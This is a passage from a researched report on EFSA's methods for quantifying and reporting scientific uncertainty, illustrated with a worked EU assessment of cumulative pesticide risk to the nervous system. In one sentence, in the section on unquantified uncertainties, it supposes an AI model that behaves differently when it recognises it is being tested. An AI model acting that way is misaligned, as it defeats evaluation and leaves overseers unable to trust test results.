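If the assessors knew that concentration and consumption were independent, they could lower the limit by only half a percentage point, to 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. If consumption could be above 0.2 kg/day only when the concentration was also above 10 mg/kg, the limit would be 10%.

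The probability that intake exceeds 2 mg/day may be lower than this limit, because intake can stay below that level even when one input is higher than expected. For example, a concentration of 12 mg/kg and consumption of 0.1 kg/day give an intake of 1.2 mg/day. The limit also rises with every input, so ten inputs with a limit of 5% each would give a combined limit of 50%, which may be too high to inform a decision.

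The simple version of the method works for any calculation in which raising an input always raises the result. It also works for inputs that lower the result when raised, such as body weight, if assessors consider the probability that the input is below a chosen value.

Assessors can also use the method to check how cautious an assessment is. They often choose a cautious value for each input and call the result conservative without giving a probability. If each of four inputs has at most a 5% probability of being worse than assumed, the result has at most a 20% probability of being worse than calculated. Benford and colleagues recommend considering the method more often for this purpose, including when calibrating standardised procedures.

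Assessors can apply the same reasoning to variability, using shares of the population instead of probabilities. In another melamine example, they choose a concentration that is too low for only 2% of one-year-olds who eat contaminated chocolate. They also choose a share of milk powder, an amount of chocolate and a body weight, each not cautious enough for 1% of these children. The exposure calculated from these four values is then too low for at most 5% of the children. Because the assessors do not know the four values exactly, they apply the method again to their uncertainty. If each value has at most a 2.5% probability of being worse than assumed, there is at most a 10% probability that more than 5% of the children have an exposure above 13.9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

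### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation uses a full probability distribution for each input. A computer draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution that shows how probable different answers are.

If the assessment also involves variability, the computer can run two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, it draws a possible value for each uncertain quantity, such as the mean body weight of one-year-olds. In the inner loop, it simulates many children using those values. Each pass through the outer loop produces one possible population, and the differences between these populations show how uncertain the assessors are about, for example, the exposure of the most heavily exposed 5%.

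Benford and colleagues apply several methods to the highest melamine exposure of any child aged one. The table compares three of them, with exposure in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Method | What assessors supply for each input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval analysis | Lowest and highest possible value | Between 5.5 and 33.3 |
| Probability bounds analysis | A value and a limit on the probability that the input is worse | At most 10% probability of more than 18.8 |
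| Monte Carlo simulation | A full probability distribution | Median 10.6, with 95% probability of between 7.7 and 14.8 |

The inputs were illustrative, so these figures are not a real assessment of melamine, but they show what assessors gain from the extra work. In the simulation, the probability of an exposure above 14.8 is only 2.5%. Probability bounds analysis could not rule out a 10% probability of exceeding 18.8, because it allows for every possible dependence and uses only one point from each distribution.

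Whether the gain matters depends on the decision. If the question were only whether the highest exposure was above the tolerable daily intake of 0.5, interval analysis would be enough, because even the lowest value in the interval is 11 times higher.

A disadvantage of Monte Carlo simulation is that assessors must specify all important dependencies. For example, older children eat more and weigh more, and a simulation that ignored this could combine a ten-year-old's portion with a toddler's weight. Depending on the calculation, leaving out a dependency can make a risk look larger or smaller than it is. A simulation can therefore produce a detailed and convincing curve that is less reliable than a rough bound.

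Whichever calculation they use, assessors must then adjust the result for the smaller sources of uncertainty they left out and for doubts about the model itself. No model is exactly right, so they judge how far its result might be from the real value.

### Too little data and too much subjectivity

A frequent objection is that assessors often have too little data to give a probability. Benford and colleagues reply that experts can give one for any well-defined question if they have some relevant evidence. Without any, they could not give a probability, but they could not draw a scientific conclusion either. This is a good reply to anyone who would write "unlikely" instead, because that word also expresses a judgement about probability and needs just as much evidence.

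The reply does not settle how decision-makers can tell a well-supported probability from a poorly supported one. An expert with one weak study and another with twenty good ones might both answer "5–10%". Experts can give a wider range when the evidence is weak, but the reader cannot tell whether they have.

The IPCC rates the evidence and the agreement between experts separately, and uses probabilities only if the evidence is robust, agreement is high, or both. EFSA does not set this condition. Benford and colleagues agree with Granger Morgan and other researchers, who argued in 2009 that subjective probability can be used whatever the state of the evidence, if the question is well-defined.

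EFSA's approach seems more useful to a decision-maker who has to act soon, since they most need to know what the experts think when the evidence is thin. But ratings of the evidence are worth reporting beside the probability, because someone deciding whether to wait for another study needs to know how easily its results could change the experts' minds.

Other critics regard subjective judgement as unscientific or guesswork. Benford and colleagues point out that scientists also use judgement when they select studies, choose a statistical model or decide whether data from one country apply to another. EFSA's experts must base their judgements on evidence and document their reasoning. Expressing those judgements as numbers lets the experts see where they disagree and discuss it.

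These points show that judgement is unavoidable, but not that experts' probabilities are accurate. Testing their accuracy would require comparing many of them with the true answers. This is difficult when nobody is likely to learn the answer, as with the highest melamine exposure of any child in Europe. The replies to the 26 concerns rely on sound methods and probability theory, and do not cite such a comparison for EFSA's own experts.

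Elicitation also does not reliably correct the judgement of experts who have a personal interest in the answer. EFSA addresses this with separate rules that require experts to declare their interests and exclude them from discussions where they have a conflict.

### False precision

Numbers can look more precise than the judgements behind them. EFSA advises experts to give a range if a single figure seems too precise, and to widen the range if it seems too narrow. This solves much of the problem, but a range also has exact limits. An expert who cannot choose between 5% and 10% may be equally unsure whether the range should end at 10% or 12%. Calculations can make the problem worse, because a result such as 14.5% looks like a measurement even if it comes from two rough judgements. Assessors can avoid this by rounding.

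The theory of imprecise probability defines ranges directly. De Finetti assumed that a person places a single value on a contract. Benford and colleagues explain that in 1991 the statistician Peter Walley allowed two values, the most a person would pay for the contract and the least they would accept instead of it. If the contract pays €100 when a statement is true, an expert might pay at most €5 for it but accept no less than €20 instead. The expert's probability that the statement is true is then 5–20%.

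EFSA's definition of an approximate probability implies that experts could narrow the range by thinking for longer. Walley's theory differs slightly, because the range may be all that the evidence supports, in which case only more evidence would narrow it. Traditional Bayesians accept only exact probabilities.

EFSA does not make its experts choose between these views, because the calculations, including the proof of the 15% limit, are the same on either one. But a decision-maker would benefit from knowing which kind of range they have, since one calls for another meeting and the other for another study. More advanced calculations with imprecise probabilities are difficult, and researchers have not yet applied them widely. EFSA's guidance mostly uses the simplest version, probability bounds analysis.

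### Deep uncertainty

The most fundamental objection is that some uncertainty should not be expressed as a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy, took a similar view in 2010. He distinguished risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance by how well people understand the possible outcomes and their probabilities. He recommended different methods for each, some of which involve the public and other interested groups. Researchers often call uncertainties that are hard to quantify "deep". These are most likely to arise with novel or complex problems, which would include many questions about advanced AI.

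Benford and colleagues reply that Knight himself accepted the term "subjective probability" for what he called uncertainty. This argument is weak because Knight's acceptance of the term doesn't show that a subjective probability is a good basis for decisions.

EFSA has a better answer to the claim that nobody can give probabilities without knowing all the possible outcomes. To judge whether a concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg, an expert needs a clear definition of that outcome, but not a list of everything else that could happen. The outcome may, however, come about in ways the expert has not considered. The supporting opinion warns of a related error, underestimating the probability of alternatives that nobody has spelled out.

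Their strongest point is that Stirling's four conditions apply to individual sources of uncertainty, not to whole assessments. An assessment of a new contaminant might include good data on what people eat, a few measurements of the contaminant and almost no knowledge of its long-term effects. If the assessors refused to use any probabilities because they knew so little about the long-term effects, they would waste what they know about the other two. Methods that involve the public may still help, but they are outside EFSA's remit, so whoever receives the assessment has to decide whether to use them.

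EFSA also concedes part of the objection. In principle, experts can give a probability for any well-defined question, but Benford and colleagues accept that in practice experts may be unable to quantify some sources of uncertainty even roughly. The guidance has no independent test for this and relies on what the experts feel able to say, so a confident panel may give a probability where a cautious one with the same evidence would decline. How an assessment treats the sources left out of the probability is therefore as important as the probability itself.

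## Reporting what could not be quantified

In EFSA's terms, an unquantified uncertainty is a source of uncertainty that assessors have identified but cannot include in any probability judgement, even roughly. They may be unable to define the question well enough, or the question may be clear but they have no idea how large the uncertainty is or how much it could change the result. To find such sources, Benford and colleagues suggest that assessors try to quantify everything at once and see where they get stuck.

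Suppose assessors are studying a contaminant in breakfast cereal. From the available data, they are 95% sure that eating the cereal every day for a year would damage the kidneys of no more than 1 in 10,000 children. But toasting the cereal turns some of the contaminant into a second substance. Nobody has tested whether this substance is toxic, and the assessors feel unable to give any probability that it is.

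### A probability with a condition attached

The 95% now depends on an assumption about the second substance. If the assessors don't mention that substance, they have in effect assumed it is harmless, because their calculation leaves it out. Benford and colleagues warn that not mentioning a source of uncertainty often amounts to assuming it has no effect, so they require assessors to choose an assumption and write it down. The conclusion is then conditional, meaning that it holds only if the stated assumptions about the unquantified uncertainties are true.

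EFSA's 2008 statement on melamine, an early example, estimated that exposure in a high-exposure scenario would exceed the tolerable daily intake, but added that nobody knew whether such a scenario could occur in Europe.

A little arithmetic shows how much a condition can matter. Let C stand for the assessors' conclusion and A for their assumption that the second substance is harmless. P(C | A) means the probability of C if A is true. Then:

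P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

The assessors have given only P(C | A), the probability of the conclusion if A is true, which is 95%. If A were 99% probable, the conclusion would be at least 94% probable. If A were only 50% probable, the probability of the conclusion could be as low as 47.5%. Since the assessors can say nothing about how probable A is, the probability of the conclusion could be close to zero.

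Decision-makers therefore cannot tell from a conditional conclusion how probable the conclusion is overall. Benford and colleagues recognise this and ask assessors to consider whether such a conclusion is worth offering as advice or whether to report the assessment as inconclusive.

A conclusion that depends on an assumption can still be useful. Decision-makers learn which study to fund, and sometimes they can influence whether the assumption comes true. If a conclusion assumes that food companies will follow a new hygiene rule, for example, the authorities can enforce the rule.

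### What assessors must report

EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, a short online summary of the rules, lists six things to describe for each unquantified source of uncertainty. The table applies them to the cereal.

| What to describe | Example |
|---|---|
| The part of the assessment affected | The assessment of hazard |
| The cause | Nobody has tested the toxicity of the substance that forms during toasting |
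| How it affects the result, but not how much | If the substance damages kidneys, the assessment underestimates the harm |
| Why it is difficult to quantify | There are no data on this substance or any similar one |
| What the assessors assumed | The substance is harmless |
| What could reduce it or make it easier to quantify | A toxicity study of the substance |

The full description of what could not be quantified can go in the body of the report, but the summary has to include a brief version next to the probability. Benford and colleagues consider the assumption the most important item to report, because decision-makers cannot be expected to work out what the assessors assumed.

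Decision-makers then have to choose whether to ignore the source of uncertainty, commission research or take precautions, and each choice implies a view of how large that uncertainty might be.

### The ban on "minor" and "unlikely"

When assessors describe an unquantified source of uncertainty, they must not use words that suggest how large or probable its effect is, such as "negligible", "minor", "large", "likely" or "unlikely". An assessor with grounds for calling an effect minor has some idea of its size, and so can make at least a rough probability judgement. Benford and colleagues tell assessors in this position to return to the probability and include the source in it.

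The cereal assessors might be tempted to write:

- "We are 95% certain that no more than 1 in 10,000 children would suffer kidney damage. The toxicity of the substance formed during toasting is unknown, but it is unlikely to change this conclusion."

The second sentence sounds reassuring, but it contradicts the first. On EFSA's scale "unlikely" means 10–33%. If the assessors think there is a 10–33% probability that the substance turns a correct conclusion into a wrong one, they have to add this to the 5% probability that the conclusion was wrong anyway. The total is 15–38%, so they should have written:

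- "Taking into account the substance formed during toasting, we are 62–85% certain that no more than 1 in 10,000 children would suffer kidney damage."

If they had no basis for the word "unlikely", they should have written:

- "If the substance formed during toasting is harmless, we are 95% certain that no more than 1 in 10,000 children would suffer kidney damage. We cannot assess the probability that it is harmless, because nobody has tested it or any similar substance."

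Readers may also take "unlikely" to mean a probability well below 10–33%. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, cite experiments in which people mostly associated "unlikely" and "improbable" with things that never happen. Someone who understands the word that way would conclude from the first version that the second substance does not matter.

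### Inconclusive results and plain answers

An assessment is inconclusive if assessors cannot exclude any probability from 0% to 100%, and this may apply to only part of a question. In 2017, for example, EFSA assessed the risk to animals from zearalenone, a toxin that moulds produce in feed. It reached conclusions for sheep, pigs, dogs, fish and poultry, but had too little data to do so for cattle, ducks, goats, horses, rabbits, mink and cats.

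"Inconclusive" can also mean only that assessors have not reached practical certainty, which is a probability close enough to 0% or 100% for the decision at hand. Where the law requires a plain answer such as "safe", they cannot give one without practical certainty.

Suppose assessors and decision-makers have agreed on a certainty level of 95% for a food additive. Assessors who are 98% sure that the additive meets the legal definition of "safe" can call it safe, as long as they record the 98%, for instance in an annex. Assessors who are 90% sure have to write that they "cannot conclude". Assessors who had no idea would have to write the same, although a decision-maker might treat the two cases very differently. EFSA advises assessors whose assessment "is not totally uncertain" to state what the science can say and quantify the uncertainty, unless the law or the decision-maker accepts only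 plain answers. It also tells them to specify how certain each plain answer is and make this available to interested parties, for example in an FAQ.

An unquantified source of uncertainty makes a plain answer hard to justify. If the 98% depends on an untested assumption, the assessors are not 98% sure that the additive is safe. So it seems they should report that they cannot reach a conclusion, unless the decision-makers have knowingly accepted the assumption.

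Assessors must also check that their conclusion agrees with their uncertainty analysis. A report's summary cannot call a product safe if its annex gives an 80% probability that it is safe and the agreed level is 95%. One objection to the draft guidance was that an uncertainty analysis might undermine the assessors' conclusion. Benford and colleagues reply that assessors should then reconsider both, and revise one or both until they match each other and what the science supports.

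This is sensible, but it lets assessors who are attached to a conclusion adjust the analysis to fit it. Readers could judge such changes if the assessors recorded what they changed at this stage and why.

### Unknown unknowns

Unknown unknowns are limitations of knowledge that assessors are unaware of, so they appear neither in the probability nor on the list of unquantified sources. Every assessment is conditional on none of them mattering, and on the assessors' expertise and the time they had.

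Because these conditions always apply, Benford and colleagues do not require assessors to repeat them in each report. They expect decision-makers to keep them in mind and, for instance, to allow more time for assessments of critical issues. This may work for Commission officials who read EFSA's opinions regularly, but someone who reads a single report could easily think that "95% certain" covers everything that might be wrong. Adding one standard sentence to each report would correct that with little effort.

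### Writing for different audiences

EFSA publishes over 500 assessments and reports a year, but only about a tenth come with a press release, video or other material for a wider audience. Hart and colleagues divide readers into three levels: entry, informed and technical. Communicators write for entry-level readers, such as people who read only the top of a news story, and for informed readers, who want some detail. Assessors write the scientific report for technical readers. The table summarises the advice most relevant to unquantified sources of uncertainty.

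| Level | Sources of uncertainty | Inconclusive assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | State that uncertainties exist | State clearly that EFSA cannot give a conclusion, and very briefly why |
| Informed | Briefly describe the sources with the biggest impact | Describe the main sources in more detail, and any data that would help |
| Technical | Describe the sources left out of a probability distribution, and state explicitly if a probability cannot be assessed | Explain which sources prevented a conclusion |

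At both the entry and informed levels, communicators also have to state any conditions or assumptions behind a conclusion. Hart and colleagues give the example of an assessment that assumes consumers comply fully with dietary advice and "would change if compliance was partial".

EFSA does not always follow this rule in its own examples. Its *for Communicators*, an online checklist based on the 2019 guidance, includes sample texts about carbendazim, a fungicide, in apples eaten by British toddlers. According to the shorter text, experts are 95% certain that between 1 and 40 in every 10,000 daily intakes would exceed the safe level. Only the longer text adds that this range reflects just five sources of uncertainty and that the experts considered others separately. Readers of the shorter text would assume the 95% covered every source of uncertainty.

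Another piece of advice is that communicators should make clear that the assessors took every uncertainty they mention into account, so that readers don't think the uncertainties undermine the conclusion. That reassurance is accurate for a source that the assessors included in their probability, but it fits unquantified sources badly. In the cereal example, the assessors took the second substance into account only by assuming that it was harmless. If it turned out to be toxic, it could undermine the conclusion, so communicators should state the assumption instead.

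There is little evidence on how readers understand such statements. Hart and colleagues reviewed 57 papers but found none on how to communicate an inconclusive assessment or a plain conclusion, so they based this advice on their own reasoning. EFSA also ran focus groups with 39 people and an online survey that drew over 1,900 responses. These studies compared ways of expressing probability and the direction of uncertainty but did not test conditional conclusions.

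In the survey, 96% of respondents considered information about uncertainty at least helpful. The respondents were probably more interested in food safety than most people, because EFSA and national food authorities had promoted the survey. In the focus groups, some members of campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations thought that uncertainties contradicted a conclusion of no health concern. That reaction would be justified if the conclusion rested on an untested assumption that nobody had mentioned.

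### Saying how without saying how much

It is hard to explain how a source of uncertainty affects the result without hinting at how much. In the cereal example, the second substance can only add to the harm. Once the assessors write this down, a careful reader can infer that the probability of their conclusion is at most 95%. By EFSA's reasoning, the assessors have then made a rough probability judgement and should report a range of 0–95%. This range is so wide that the conditional conclusion would still be worth giving beside it.

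If a source of uncertainty can only reduce the harm, its direction is much more informative. Suppose the second substance were known to be harmless, and the only open question was whether toasting also destroys some of the contaminant. The assessors could then say unconditionally that they were at least 95% certain of their conclusion. A source like this does not belong on the list of unquantified uncertainties, even if nobody can say how large its effect is.

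Assessors can also hint at a scenario's probability without using a forbidden word. EFSA lets them say that the scenario is possible, but not how probable it is, so many readers will look for clues. If assessors offer a conditional conclusion when they could have reported an inconclusive assessment, readers may reasonably infer that they find the assumption plausible, since it is hard to see how else they would choose between the two.

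A what-if calculation would give decision-makers more information. Pedersen worked out how large the breakdown factor for potatoes would have to be before exposure passed the limit. The cereal assessors could likewise calculate how toxic the second substance would have to be to overturn their conclusion. They might find that it would need to be at least three times as toxic as the original contaminant. That would give other toxicologists a precise question to answer, though it would not establish whether the substance is that toxic.

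### A place to put difficult problems

Assessors can also use the list to avoid making judgements that others might criticise. The main rules refer to sources of uncertainty that assessors are unable to quantify, but the glossary in Benford and colleagues also includes sources they "choose not to include". If assessors move a source to the list instead of quantifying it, the probability in their summary stays high. An AI developer might be tempted to list the uncertainty about whether its model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

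The reporting rules make this less attractive. Assessors have to explain why they could not quantify a source of uncertainty, and they must mention that source next to the probability. Because magnitude words are banned, they also cannot reassure readers that a listed source is minor without putting a number on it.

These rules depend on someone checking the explanations. For each source on the list, a reviewer could ask the assessors how probable it is that the source would overturn the conclusion, and which of EFSA's nine probability bands they could rule out. If they could rule out everything above 33%, they would have a useful probability after all, and the source should come off the list. If they could rule out only the top band, 99–100%, they would have learned almost nothing, and the source could reasonably stay.

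## A complete example: pesticide residues and the nervous system

EU law requires regulators to consider the combined effects of pesticide residues in food once suitable methods exist. EFSA began developing such methods in 2007 and published its first results in April 2020. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have acute effects* (Craig, Dujardin and colleagues, 2020) assessed the short-term effects on the nervous system of residues in the food Europeans ate between 2014 and 2016. It followed the 2018 guidance for case-specific assessments, from the wording of the question to the final probability.

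The assessment covers two effects, loss of muscle strength or coordination and inhibition of the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. The second gave the more worrying results. Acetylcholinesterase breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerves and to muscles. If an insecticide blocks the enzyme, acetylcholine builds up and overstimulates the nerves and muscles. Craig and colleagues included 47 pesticides known to inhibit the enzyme, all organophosphorus compounds or N-methyl carbamates.

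### One margin for many pesticides

For a single pesticide, the margin of exposure is the highest dose that did no observable harm to animals, divided by the amount a person takes in. A large margin means a low exposure. To cover several pesticides at once, EFSA calculates a combined margin:

1 / combined margin = 1 / margin₁ + 1 / margin₂ + 1 / margin₃ + …

Suppose a child takes in 1/200 of the harmless dose of one pesticide and 1/300 of the harmless dose of another in one day. The sum is 1/120, so the combined margin is 120, which is lower than the separate margins of 200 and 300. The formula assumes that the pesticides add up as if each were a stronger or weaker version of the same substance.

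In September 2018, before EFSA published any results, the EU member states agreed that the combined margin should be at least 100 at the 99.9th percentile of exposure. This means that it may fall below 100 on no more than one in every 1,000 days, counted across everyone in the population. The figure of 100 matches the default safety factor in toxicology. A lower margin does not automatically mean there is a risk, as *Chemical Food Safety in Europe Under the Spotlight* (2025) explains, but it suggests that decision-makers should consider acting.

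The member states thus settled the quantity, the percentile and the limit in advance, much as the guidance recommends, but not how certain EFSA had to be that the margin was high enough. They accepted the threshold on condition that the assumptions behind the calculation were "sufficiently conservative", without attaching a probability to that phrase.

Craig and colleagues turned this into a well-defined question for each population they studied, asking whether the margin at the 99.9th percentile would be below 100 if every source of uncertainty were resolved.

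### What the model calculated

The ten populations were adults in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany and Italy; children in Bulgaria, France and the Netherlands; and toddlers in Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. For each one, EFSA and the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, combined records of what people ate in a day with official residue tests on 30 widely eaten plant foods. They used separate software and got nearly identical results.

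The member states had chosen the model's assumptions to be cautious. For example, if nobody had measured how much of a pesticide survives cooking or milling, they assumed that all of it reached the consumer.

On these assumptions, the margin was below 100 in eight of the ten populations. It was 40 for Dutch toddlers, between 49 and 61 for the other toddlers and children, 95 for German adults and 96 for Italian adults. Only Belgian adults, at 102, and Czech adults, at 120, passed. But at the 99th percentile the margin was above 100 in every population, so it fell below 100 only on the 1% of days with the highest exposure.

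On about three-quarters of those days for toddlers and children, a single pesticide on a single food accounted for more than 80% of the exposure. Chlorpyrifos on apples and triazophos on beans with pods contributed most. About 95% of these pesticide-food combinations involved residues above the legal limit. When EFSA left out all samples that exceeded the limit by more than half, the margin for Dutch toddlers rose from 40 to 172, and every population passed.

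This calculation suggests that better enforcement would reduce the highest exposures. It does not answer the original question, because the illegal residues were in food on the market.

### Scoring 34 sources of uncertainty

The working group used the guidance's checklist to examine every input and every part of the model, and found 34 sources of uncertainty. Three exposure experts and two toxicologists then scored the sources in their own field. For each source, they estimated the factor by which the margin would change if they had perfect information about that source. A factor of 2 would mean that the real margin was twice the calculated one, so the risk was lower than it looked. They gave each factor as a range they considered at least 90% likely to contain the true value.

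To avoid ten rounds of scoring, they did this only for German adults, whose food survey was by far the largest, with 10,419 people.

For acetylcholinesterase inhibition, 21 of the 34 sources were minor, meaning the experts expected that resolving any one of them would change the margin by no more than about 20%. Two more concerned the limited numbers of people surveyed and foods tested, which the model already took into account. Of the other 11, six were likely to raise the margin if they changed it much, four were likely to lower it, and one could do either. The table shows some of them.

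| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the margin if resolved |
|---|---|
| Harmless doses taken from imperfect animal studies | 1.2 to 5 times higher |
| Official tests that target suspect foods | Little change, or up to 5 times higher |
| Missing data on cooking and other processing | Little change, or up to twice as high |
| Washing and peeling of fruit and vegetables | Little change, or up to twice as high |
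| Foods outside the 30 in the model | Little change, or lower |
| Breakdown products that the model left out | Little change, or lower |
| Harm that builds up over several days | Little change, or lower |

The experts could easily have listed one source of uncertainty as unquantified. Food sometimes contains unapproved insecticides that are of the same chemical types but were not among the 47, and at their meeting the experts found it hard to say how much these mattered. They later looked up the official test results and found that each had appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 tests, mostly on minor foods such as herbs, tea and wild mushrooms. They concluded that the effect on the margin was limited, although nobody had established safe intakes for many of these substances.

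### Two judgements and a multiplication

The experts next judged the combined effect of all the sources in each field. Two more toxicologists joined for this step, making seven experts. They used the Sheffield method. A facilitator from the working group asked them what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion.

| | Exposure factor | Toxicology factor |
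|---|---|---|
| Plausible range | 0.9 to 3 | 0.5 to 6 |
| Probability that it is below 1 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Other judgements | 65% above 1.5; 30% above 2 | 75% above 2; 10% above 4 |
| Median of the fitted curve | About 1.7 | About 2.7 |

The exposure experts mainly expected processing, washing and peeling to remove more residue than the model assumed, and official sampling to make food look more contaminated than it was. They had some evidence for this. In one study, apple peel contained 0.8 milligrams of chlorpyrifos residue per kilogram and the flesh only 0.005. But EFSA had no data on how often people wash or peel their apples.

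The toxicologists had several reasons to think the pesticides were less harmful than the animal studies implied. Laboratories often test only a few widely spaced doses, so the highest dose without an effect can be far below the dose at which harm begins. Many studies gave animals the pesticide through a stomach tube, which tends to produce stronger effects than the same amount in food. At low doses, the liver also breaks down much of an organophosphorus compound before it reaches the brain.

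However, the model may have underestimated the risk in one respect, because it counted each day separately. Organophosphorus compounds can disable the enzyme permanently, so their effect may build up from one day to the next.

RIVM's software had produced 100 possible values of the margin for each population. A Monte Carlo simulation then multiplied each value by 100,000 random pairs of the two factors, which gave ten million adjusted margins per population. The share of these below 100 was the calculated probability that the population crossed the threshold.

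| Population | Margin from the model | Median margin after adjustment | Calculated probability of a margin below 100 | Experts' final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian adults | 102 | 471 | 0.2% | Less than 1% |
| Czech adults | 120 | 552 | 0.1% | Less than 1% |
| German adults | 95 | 429 | 0.3% | Less than 1% |
| Italian adults | 96 | 443 | 0.3% | Less than 1% |
| Bulgarian children | 49 | 218 | 6.8% | 1–10% |
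| French children | 59 | 271 | 2.9% | Less than 5% |
| Dutch children | 52 | 239 | 4.5% | 1–10% |
| Danish toddlers | 60 | 270 | 2.8% | Less than 5% |
| Dutch toddlers | 40 | 183 | 11.7% | 5–20% |
| UK toddlers | 61 | 274 | 2.8% | Less than 5% |

The adjusted margins are between four and five times as high as the model's, as one would expect from multiplying 1.7 by 2.7.

### The last judgement

The simulation treated the exposure and toxicology factors as independent and applied factors for German adults to everyone else, including toddlers. In the last step, the experts judged how much these simplifications, and anything else still missing, should change the calculated probabilities.

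The factors could depend on each other because both reflected the few pesticides that dominated the result. If better toxicology showed that other pesticides mattered more, the exposure experts might have to revise their factor too. The experts found this very hard to judge unaided, so the team repeated the simulation with different degrees of dependence. For Dutch toddlers, the probability of a margin below 100 rose from 12% to 16% with a correlation of 0.5, which the experts considered the highest realistic value, and to 19% with perfect correlation.

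The experts also noted that apples and table grapes accounted for over 40% of the highest exposures among Dutch toddlers, so washing and peeling would probably make more difference for them than for German adults. They therefore chose a lower probability, 5–20%.

The experts changed the other probabilities just as little. Each final range includes the calculated figure, and the added width mostly reflects how difficult the judgement was. The small changes are reassuring because this was the least orderly part of the process. The experts ran out of time at their three-day meeting, so one of the exposure experts drafted the remaining judgements and the others revised them by email.

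Craig and colleagues concluded that exposure did not reach the threshold in any of the ten populations. They were more than 99% certain of this for all four adult groups and more than 95% certain for French children and for Danish and UK toddlers. Their certainty was 90–99% for Bulgarian and Dutch children and 80–95% for Dutch toddlers. For the effects on muscle strength and coordination, it was above 95% in every population.

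### How judgement reversed the result

The model's figures alone put eight of the ten populations on the unsafe side of the threshold, but after the uncertainty analysis, all ten were likely to be on the safe side.

There is a good case for the analysis. The member states had asked for cautious assumptions, and the model could not show how cautious they were. The experts' factors let decision-makers see which assumptions affected the margin of 40, in which direction and roughly by how much. Otherwise, they would have had to accept the margin as calculated or dismiss it because the assumptions were "conservative". The experts also considered sources of uncertainty that made the risk look too small, so they did not simply discount the model's result.

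The analysis also exposed a serious weakness in the model's confidence intervals. For Dutch toddlers, the model gave a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 50, which looks precise and lies entirely below 100. This interval accounted for little more than the uncertainty from the limited number of people and food samples. After adjustment, the 95% interval was 66 to 424. The two intervals do not overlap in any of the ten populations.

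But the conclusion depends heavily on the factors, especially for some populations. German adults needed a factor of only 1.05 to reach a margin of 100, while Dutch toddlers needed 2.5. In a rough calculation with the medians, the exposure factor alone would raise the margin for Dutch toddlers only to about 69. Bulgarian and Dutch children would also stay below 100, and the other three groups of children and toddlers would barely exceed it. The adult results therefore look reliable, but the results for the youngest consumers depend mainly on the toxicologists' judgement of the animal studies.

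All seven experts are among the assessment's ten authors. Four of them had also co-written EFSA's earlier report, which selected the pesticides and their harmless doses. Dujardin had co-written the model that converts foods such as bread into raw ingredients such as wheat. The experts were therefore partly judging how cautious their own work had been. They knew its weaknesses better than outsiders would and, unlike an AI developer, had no product to sell. But no outside expert gave a factor, and the Sheffield method does not include testing experts on questions with known answers. A second group of toxicologists could have judged the same evidence separately, as a check that required fairly little extra work.

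An adjusted margin of 100 may be less protective than the same margin in a routine assessment. The toxicologists estimated what the margin would be if perfect studies had shown, for each pesticide, the dose that reduces the enzyme's activity by 20%, which decision-makers had already chosen as the critical level for this effect. However, the ordinary factor of 100 applies to doses from imperfect studies, and any caution that results from widely spaced doses is part of the protection it gives. Pedersen had raised a similar concern about removing a cautious assumption without changing the rest of a procedure. Craig and colleagues did analyse the other uncertainties in their calculation, as Pedersen thought necessary, but they took the threshold of 100 as given.

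The probabilities also apply only to the question as the team defined it. The assessment left out possible harm to the developing brain because company dossiers contained too little data on it. Someone who reads that EFSA is 95% certain about toddlers could easily assume that the assessment included this effect.

Better data could replace some of the judgement. Craig and colleagues recommended estimating harmful doses from all the doses in a study, rather than from the highest one without an effect, and compiling a fuller list of measurements of how processing changes residues. Four years later, *Prioritisation of pesticides and target organ systems for dietary cumulative risk assessment* (2024) again recommended work on that list.

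### What happened to the percentages

EFSA used the same approach in several other assessments. On the day it published the nervous-system results, it also published a report on the thyroid by the same ten authors, *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* (Craig, Dujardin and colleagues, 2020). They found that, for an underactive thyroid, the model's margins were already at or above 100 in all ten populations. The experts' adjustments raised those margins by a factor of about two to four, so their judgement reinforced the model's result.

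*Comparison of cumulative dietary exposure to pesticide residues* (Dujardin, 2021) repeated the exposure calculations for the thyroid and nervous system with data from 2016 to 2018 and found no significant change. *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* (Anagnostopoulos, Anastassiadou and colleagues, 2022) studied malformations of the head in unborn children. It concluded, with varying certainty, that the margin was above 100 for women of childbearing age in 14 populations.

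The closest follow-up was *Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* (Anastassiadou, Choi and colleagues, 2021). It identified 35 sources of uncertainty and used 12 experts instead of seven. The model again put eight of ten populations below 100, and the experts again concluded that none crossed the threshold, but this time they were much less sure. Their certainty was above 85% or 90% for adults, but only 67–90% for four of the child and toddler groups, 60–90% for Danish toddlers and 50–90% for French children.

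The summary of EFSA's annual survey of pesticide residues leaves out these differences. *The 2023 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (Carrasco Cabrera, Di Piazza and colleagues, 2025) states in its summary that earlier assessments of combined exposure found that the threshold "was not exceeded", without giving a level of certainty. *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food* (Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) repeats the statement in its summary.

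Both summaries contain many probabilities, but these concern single pesticides and do not express how sure the experts are of a conclusion. In the 2025 report, for instance, the probability that a consumer exceeds the safe intake on a given day is below one in a million for 292 of 353 pesticides. This probability describes variability, meaning how often high intakes occur among consumers.

The member states had set a threshold for the margin, but they had not set the level of certainty that EFSA's guidance requires for a plain answer like this. Both summaries state that the threshold was not exceeded, but neither mentions that the experts had put the probability of this as low as 50% for French children.

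## How the guidance has been applied, what it costs and where it was disputed

Few EFSA panels can put as much effort into analysing uncertainty as the team that studied pesticides and the nervous system. From April 2016 to May 2017, a trial of the draft guidance gave the first indication of how the other panels would cope.

### The trial year

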